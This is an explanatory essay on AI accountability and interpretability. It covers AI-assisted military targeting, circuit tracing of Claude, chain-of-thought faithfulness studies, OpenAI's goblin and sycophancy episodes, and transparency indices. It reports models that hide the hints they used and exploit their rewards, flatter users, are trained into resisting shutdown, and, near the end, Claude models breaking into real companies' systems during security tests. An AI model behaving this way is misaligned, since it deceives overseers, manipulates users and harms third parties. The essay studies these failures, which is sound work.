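Palantir denies responsibility, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Outsiders cannot test this without the military's records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. To find out, Anthropic would need to know what the military asked Claude and what staff did with the answers, which a military customer has good reason to keep secret. Amodei's uncertainty therefore probably has little to do with the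 difficulty of understanding neural networks.

The Pentagon opened a further investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an official had told the Associated Press the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

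### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers had debated such cases for years. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*, meaning that when they cause harm, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine usually can, and a user who ignores the instructions takes over the blame. But a learning machine develops its own rules from experience, so neither its developer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.

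The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that blame will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. That person is usually the one nearest to the machine when it fails.

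A common reply to Matthias is that people who choose to use an unpredictable system remain answerable for the results. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares them to dog handlers. A handler can't read a dog's mind or predict its every move, but can be expected to know its training and limits and to judge when it is safe to use. If the dog bites a child at a playground, we can ask why the handler brought it there without knowing what went on in its brain. Wood argues that thinking of soldiers and doctors as handlers of AI systems makes their responsibility clear and traceable.

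The Herzberg case gives little support to Matthias's argument. Uber could not have predicted this sequence of labels, but it knew that its software would make this kind of mistake, which is why it employed safety drivers. It also chose when the car would brake and how many people would watch the road. Uber controlled those choices and could foresee their risks, so it can be blamed for them even though the labels remain unexplained.

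Elish's idea describes the criminal outcome well, except that a person in a moral crumple zone has little control, and Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by looking up. She deserved some of the blame, but only she was convicted, even though Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and rarely checked on her. Wood's reply gives the best account of who should have answered for the crash, since Uber made most of the decisions that left Herzberg unprotected. But prosecutors do not have to bring charges on that basis, and Polk did not explain in the letter why Uber's decisions fell short of a crime.

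The Minab strike would leave a responsibility gap only if it resulted from something Maven or Claude did that nobody could have foreseen. The reporting so far points to an old record and missing or ignored checks, which people could have foreseen and corrected. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. This judgment applies to the US military whether or not AI selected the school.

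The officials who prepare target packages could still become a moral crumple zone. The early leaks mentioned them, and the final report could blame them for missing what their superiors had given them only minutes to check. Blame could also fall on the software, which would protect commanders much as Vasquez's conviction protected Uber.

Wood's reply fits the available evidence best, but the comparison with a handler is weaker here because someone who approves targets at the pace Feldstein describes has little time to judge as a handler would. More of the responsibility then belongs to the commanders who set that pace and, if CNN's sources are right, to whoever decided to skip the checks. The Pentagon's investigators may already know who made that decision.

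## How Claude adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Amodei could not say what part Claude played at Minab because Anthropic lacked the military's records. By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers studied how an earlier Claude model does arithmetic, they could inspect every parameter and repeat any calculation. They still needed special tools to find out how it added 36 and 59.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers found with their tools that it had instead estimated the sum at about 92, worked out separately that the last digit must be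 5, and combined the two results.

This method works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the right answer. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, which is three away, rather than 85, which is seven away.

### Why single units are hard to read

This method may be hard to find by examining Claude's units one at a time. Each unit in the staircase-lamp networks had a job that a reader could put into words, but many units in large networks seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a unit in an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

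The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over several units. For example, two units can represent three concepts, A, B and C. To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later unit multiplies each of the two outputs by the value that output has when only that concept is present, then adds the results.

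| Concepts present | First unit | Second unit | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only one concept is present, only its own reading is positive, so the network can tell all three apart. But someone who looks only at the first unit sees −0.5 for both B and C. When A and B are both present, their readings drop to 0.5, so the arrangement suits concepts that rarely occur together.

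### How the researchers traced the sum

To get around superposition, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of Claude. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *attention* layers move information between tokens, and its other layers process it at each token. The second network, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls a replacement model, replaces those other layers. It has 30 million units, called *features*, and its training favours using only a few at a time. With so many available, a feature can often represent a single concept.

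The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For arithmetic, they used 10,000 addition problems, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted which problems activated each feature. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as evenly spaced diagonal stripes.

They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features led to one answer. A program starts from the output, here 95, and works backwards to calculate how much each feature contributed, directly or through other features. It deletes the weak contributors, and the researchers group related features by hand. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths.

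| Stage | Rough estimate | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| 2 | Add something near 36 to something near 60 | Add something ending in 6 to something ending in 9 |
| 3 | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The second stage of the last-digit path works like a lookup table. Claude has memorised that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, as many people have. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where Claude then described carrying the 1, and found the same features active.

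### Changing a feature to test the account

An attribution graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change features inside Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For instance, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin, and the graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

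A similar test supports the account of addition. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also became active in lists of academic references. In one list, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, which add up to 18, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore helps set the last digit even when nobody has asked for a sum. The test can't rule out that something like carrying also happens in a part of the model that the graph doesn't show.

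That part could be large. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from that quarter. They say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Where the imitation differs from Claude, the graph contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why Claude drew on one word rather than another. This hid an important step when Claude was finding the opposite of "small" in French.

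The work also takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). An operator might spend that long on a single disputed answer, though on these figures the attempt would probably fail. The operator could not check thousands of answers a day this way.

### Explanations copied from people

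Lindsey and colleagues trace Claude's wrong description to its training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written. It learned to add as training adjusted its parameters towards whatever produced correct sums. Neither process required the explanation to match the method. The people in the choice-blindness experiments also gave sincere reasons for something they hadn't done, but a person who describes carrying the 1 has usually at least been taught to do it.

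In 2018, The Economist described programs with a similar weakness. Trevor Darrell's group at Berkeley took a network that recognised birds in photographs and trained a second network to match its internal activity with sentences people had written about the pictures. The second network could then explain that a bird was a Western Grebe because it had a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and red eyes. Mark Riedl's team at Georgia Tech asked people to narrate their own games of Frogger, an arcade game, and used the narratives to train a program to describe another program's moves.

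The magazine pointed out that such explainers can explain only what people can. Nobody can explain how to balance the energy supply of a large data centre, so the explainer would have no human explanation to imitate. Imitation can also mislead when people can give an explanation, as they can with birds. Suppose the first network recognised grebes by the water around them. People would still have written about the neck and the beak, so a second network trained on their sentences could mention both and be wrong about the reason. The second network had access to the first's internal activity, so it could have given the real reason, but training on human sentences did not require it to.

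### Hints that models used but did not mention

Current language models often write out a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If it were faithful, an operator could learn why a model made a decision by reading it. Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added cues to the prompts they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and an early Claude. Either the correct answer to every worked example was option A, or the user suggested an answer. When the cues pointed to wrong answers, average accuracy over 13 kinds of task fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' reasoning changed to support the wrong answers. For example, one model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting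 "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. It reasoned correctly that the phrase was part of soccer until the cue was added, when it reasoned that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting such answers, and one mentioned the cue.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic tested two that had in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Some hints were simply a user's suggestion, while others presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access. When adding a hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer on average than those that did, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

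In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on questions that contained hints to wrong answers, and gave those answers a high reward. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in their chain of thought less than 2% of the time. An operator who relied on the chain of thought would have had almost no warning that the model was exploiting its reward signal.

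An attribution graph can sometimes show such a failure directly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and told it they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine without a tool. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five, and the graph showed that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer.

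Later studies give a more favourable picture of chains of thought, at least for some tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planting hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another, then asked again with the two reversed, and looked for models that answered yes to both questions or no to both while giving plausible reasons each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. The test detects only contradictions, so a model that consistently relied on a cue it didn't mention would pass.

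METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it found that models almost always wrote out their working when they needed it to exploit a hint. That fits the addition case, where Claude can add two small numbers without writing anything down, so its later account has no effect on the answer. A chain of thought is better evidence when the model needs it to reach the answer, but an operator can't always tell when it does.

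### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic has since tried to get descriptions directly from the model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two language models. The first receives an *activation*, the list of numbers inside Claude at one point in its processing, and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers.

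Nobody knows what an activation stands for, so nobody can directly check whether the description is right. The second model provides an indirect check, because the researchers can measure how closely the numbers it rebuilds match the originals. They train both models together to improve the match, reasoning that a description that leaves out something important will lead to a poor reconstruction.

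The method has had some practical success. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and reports that the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to behave badly. According to the paper's LessWrong announcement, agents with the tool did better than those using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic has also used such tools in its inquiry into real break-ins by Claude models.

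The first model can also make up its descriptions. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but its literal meaning may still be wrong. Suppose the first model writes "a pirate ship" whenever Claude is processing Texas, and the second learns to turn "a pirate ship" back into the numbers for Texas. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the description would mislead anyone who read it.

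*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a tool for describing a model's activations in words can give implausible descriptions and still reconstruct the activations well. Training normally begins with plausible guesses that Claude makes about what a model might be thinking. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the researchers replaced these guesses with implausible statements. The resulting tool reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Further training made only a slight difference. The tool was somewhat resistant to milder changes, such as irrelevant statements mixed into the guesses. Still, if its accuracy depends on the statements it was first trained on, plausible descriptions may partly reflect Claude's guesses rather than the activation.

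*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the description also depends on which layer the researchers examine. It gives more weight to tests in which Anthropic edited a description and converted it back into numbers, which changed Claude's output, although these tests cover only specific examples. It warns developers against rewarding models for activations with harmless-looking descriptions, because a model could learn to produce such activations without behaving any better.

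### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Replacement models and autoencoders both put a second network between the researcher and the model, because the field concluded that single units were unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind that conclusion, withdrew it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study the units directly. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inside of AI models, calls the essay a working hypothesis. It is the basis for press reports, such as van Rooyen's *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (2026), that the inner workings of AI models are easier to understand than people feared.

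The essay returns to InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car unit. Cammarata now thinks that unit responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). When he and others first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. He retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of those units became easy to interpret.

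He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one unit for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller versions should have packed unrelated concepts together. This is good evidence about one image network, but that network is very small compared with a modern language model.

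The essay gives preliminary figures for language models. Cammarata counts the positive and negative outputs of each unit separately in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He estimates that about 90% of these outputs have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of units in an older model were interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures of jobs to units that gradually extend their job during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

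A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more carefully on a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each unit does. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that a unit responds to from random text with 95% accuracy.

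That last test is fairly easy. Anyone told that a unit responds to Colorado can pick out a passage about Denver from random ones. A harder test was to predict the unit's response to each token and use the predictions in place of the real unit. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching off the unit, and only for strong responses. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units have several unrelated meanings.

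Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers on an Anthropic fellowship, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates a unit and what it adds to the output. One unit in a Llama model responded to both a password-cracking program and the Gospels. The connection is the name John, which the unit adds to the output for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

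### Who doubts it

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) responds to the companion paper by testing 23 open models and counting how many units each must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. The Qwen model needed about 8% of the units in the sections it was using. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%. Although the share falls as models grow, the number of units that someone must account for to explain an answer rises. The largest Gemma model needs about twenty times as many units per token as the smallest.

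Other objections concern how much the findings show. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the results apply to those labs' unpublished models, though some of the results probably do.

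Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes it more important that Shone and Dunlap support the work and that outsiders can repeat the measurements on open models.

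The critics and Cammarata are partly talking about different things. Cammarata's figures are about how many units have a function that a person can name, while Hilton's is about how much of a model's working anyone understands, so both could be about right. Every feature in the addition graph has a simple label, but a reader who saw only the labels would not know that Claude combines an estimate with a last digit. If units turn out to be readable, researchers could stop relying on an imperfect imitation of the model, which would remove one source of error from graphs like this one, but they would still have to work out how the units combine.

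### Whether anyone can understand a whole model

For years the most ambitious researchers hoped to reverse-engineer a network completely, as a programmer might recover readable code from a finished program. Cammarata's results have revived that hope. If most units are readable at every size, a complete account mainly takes effort, and AI agents can supply much of it. He does not claim to have such an account, and he told MIT Technology Review that open questions remain about how much combinations of units matter.

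Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, by contrast, had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on particular safety problems and measure its progress on those (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). On this view, a researcher should ask a narrow question, such as whether a model is hiding a certain behaviour, and use whatever tool answers it best.

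The evidence so far favours the second view as a guide to what operators can expect now. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single units on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Units chosen without any extra training detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The units changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer could act on each of these results without understanding the rest of the model, but would need something much closer to a full account to promise that the model contains nothing else harmful.

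A full account might also be too strange or too long for a person to follow. The Economist raised this possibility about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that experts at first took for mistakes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called such processing "artificial intuition". In more recent work, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters learn concepts from the program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without any explanation in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas, but it was hard to judge how completely.

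Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, and considers that unacceptable. He hopes that other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break the solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow. Someone would then have to check that the pieces were faithful to the original, which is already difficult with natural language autoencoders.

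## OpenAI's search for the source of a verbal habit

A developer can also explain a model's behaviour by finding what in its training produced it, without looking inside the model. OpenAI tried this after its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the inquiry, which began with a word count in November 2025. By the time the company found a cause, it was already training another model with the same habit.

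### From a word count to a personality setting

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation, and the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Since the release, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started earlier.

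OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a rise of 175% could mean going from 4 mentions to 11 in every thousand responses, or in every million. At the time, OpenAI did not find the rates especially alarming, and it apparently did not pursue the matter further for several months.

OpenAI's ordinary tests did not reveal the habit. Engineers usually notice a fault when a test score falls or a training measurement jumps, and they can then look for the change that caused it. A goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong, so it has little effect on a maths or coding score. Someone who sees just one may find it charming. The habit became obvious only across many conversations and several models.

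GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, so OpenAI investigated again and found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting instructed the model to be playful, undercut pretension and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up a trend from the internet.

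The instructions could explain some of this, since a model instructed to be whimsical may well mention goblins. But they could not explain why the habit had grown from one model to the next, or why a third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy setting.

### A reward that favoured goblins

In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses to a prompt, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. One signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy signal tended to give higher scores to the responses containing either word.

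OpenAI had applied this signal only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To find out whether the habit had spread, it tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, if the share of Nerdy responses mentioning the creatures doubled from 4% to 8%, the share of other responses mentioning them might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others too.

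Later training can strengthen the habit, because developers often train a model to imitate an earlier model's responses. Suppose rewards raise the share of a model's responses that mention goblins from 1% to 5%. If the developer picks 10,000 of the model's responses as examples for the next model, about 500 will mention goblins. The next model learns the habit from them before it receives any reward, and its own responses may become examples for the model after that.

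OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were justified.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. OpenAI doesn't say when it found the cause, but much of the delay seems to have arisen because it didn't look for one after the first count.

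### How well the evidence supports the cause

OpenAI's explanation is about how the model was trained. It doesn't show which parts of the network produce the word, as methods that look inside a model try to do. It also can't explain why one answer mentioned a goblin and the next did not. It may still be more useful to the developer, because it identifies something to remove.

There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit. The reward favoured the creature words, which were most common in the setting where OpenAI had applied it. The evidence that the reward caused the whole habit is weaker. Mentions rose together with and without the Nerdy instructions, but this would also have happened if another part of the training had encouraged goblins in every conversation. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the personality, but that shows the effect of the instructions rather than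 the reward. In almost a quarter of the datasets, the reward did not favour the creatures, and OpenAI does not say how strongly it favoured them in the rest.

The blogger Bogdanovici lists other missing figures in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, including how much the instructions, the reward and the training examples each contributed to the effect. Bogdanovici also expects a model that stops mentioning goblins to develop another stylistic marker. That could well happen if the reward favoured playfulness in general and goblins were just a common way of being playful. OpenAI does not explain why mentions of creatures received higher rewards.

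OpenAI could settle much of this by training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without it but otherwise in the same way, and comparing how often they mention goblins. A third copy, trained with the reward but with no creature words in its examples, would help separate the two causes. The company reports no such test. It removed the reward and filtered the data in the same clean-up, so if later models lose the habit, nobody will know which change was responsible. Training a leading model several times would be very expensive, but a smaller model might be enough.

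Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, ran tests closer to this on Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published its training data. They study cases where a model applies a normal behaviour in the wrong place. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Their tool TURF starts from such a response, identifies the feature of the question that seems to trigger it, and looks for a matching pattern in the training data. For Tülu 3, they then removed data from the training to check whether it had caused the behaviour. They tested Claude, GPT-5.1 and other closed models only from the outside, so they could show that a fault existed but could not trace it to the data.

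The goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because anyone with the data could search for the word. Other habits can't be traced this way. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to create 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, for example by making it resist being shut down. They showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to predict a behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%, so developers may do better to have AI systems screen their data.

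Most of these datasets were designed to be hard to predict, but the problem also occurs by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic found the cause in that case, but it did not find a training cause for its models' break-ins when it searched for one.

### The update that flattered users

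A year before the goblin report, rewards had helped produce a more serious fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, encouraged their anger, reinforced their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by 27 April. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

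The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI published no real figures. It presented its explanation as an early assessment, a week after the release, so the causal evidence is thinner than in the goblin inquiry.

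OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. But none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. Some of the testers still reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had only the testers' unfavorable impressions as grounds for holding it back. It released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

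The user trial was a poor check for flattery because people who enjoy it may give it a thumbs-up, and such ratings had already helped push the model towards it in training. The testers' unease was one of the few warnings that did not depend on what users liked. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

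The software developer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin. In *2nd May 2025*, he welcomed the longer account and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). The goblin inquiry also began when a person noticed something in conversation. OpenAI checked that observation against the data within weeks of releasing GPT-5.1, but did not trace its cause until the habit had grown.

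### What a company using the model can see

OpenAI could sort ChatGPT's responses by personality setting and search both the scored responses from training and the examples used to train GPT-5.5. A company that builds a product on one of OpenAI's models has none of these records. Suppose a bank's chatbot starts mentioning goblins to customers who ask about mortgages. The bank can count the mentions in its own conversations, tell the model to stop, and compare an older version if OpenAI still offers one. It can't discover that the habit came from rewards for a personality it never used, and it might spend weeks rewriting its own instructions because it thinks they caused the problem.

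The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose to outsiders. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

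The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The table shows the share of indicators met in five areas. OpenAI's scores are for o3, its leading model when the assessment began.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | IBM | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 8% | 25% | 100% | 31% |
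| What the data contains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 100% | 38% |
| Release and updates | 63% | 75% | 100% | 69% |
| Safeguards for those who build on the model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

OpenAI therefore gives its customers a fair amount of help using its models safely, but very little information that would help them trace a model's faults to its training. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more.

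The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the index itself changed. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But companies also became less cooperative. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

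All 13 companies earned the point for publishing a log of changes to their models, the first place a customer would look if a chatbot started behaving strangely. But a log can leave out what the customer needs. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the flattering update contained too little information, and that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they number and retire versions of their models, so their customers may struggle even to tell whether the model has changed.

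Publishing a description of every reward signal would not have warned anyone about the goblins. OpenAI would have described this signal as encouraging a playful, nerdy style, because it did not know that the signal favoured goblins until it compared the scored responses. To discover the preference, a customer would need access to those responses, or a developer willing to search them on its behalf.

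## Anthropic's two explanations of the same break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic could read everything the models had done and all the reasoning they had written. On 30 July it published an explanation that relied heavily on that reasoning, but six weeks later it decided it had trusted the reasoning too much.

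### A test connected to the real internet

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises that went wrong. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data.

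Neither company noticed the break-ins until after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began reviewing 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents within two days. Two of the affected organisations had not detected anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

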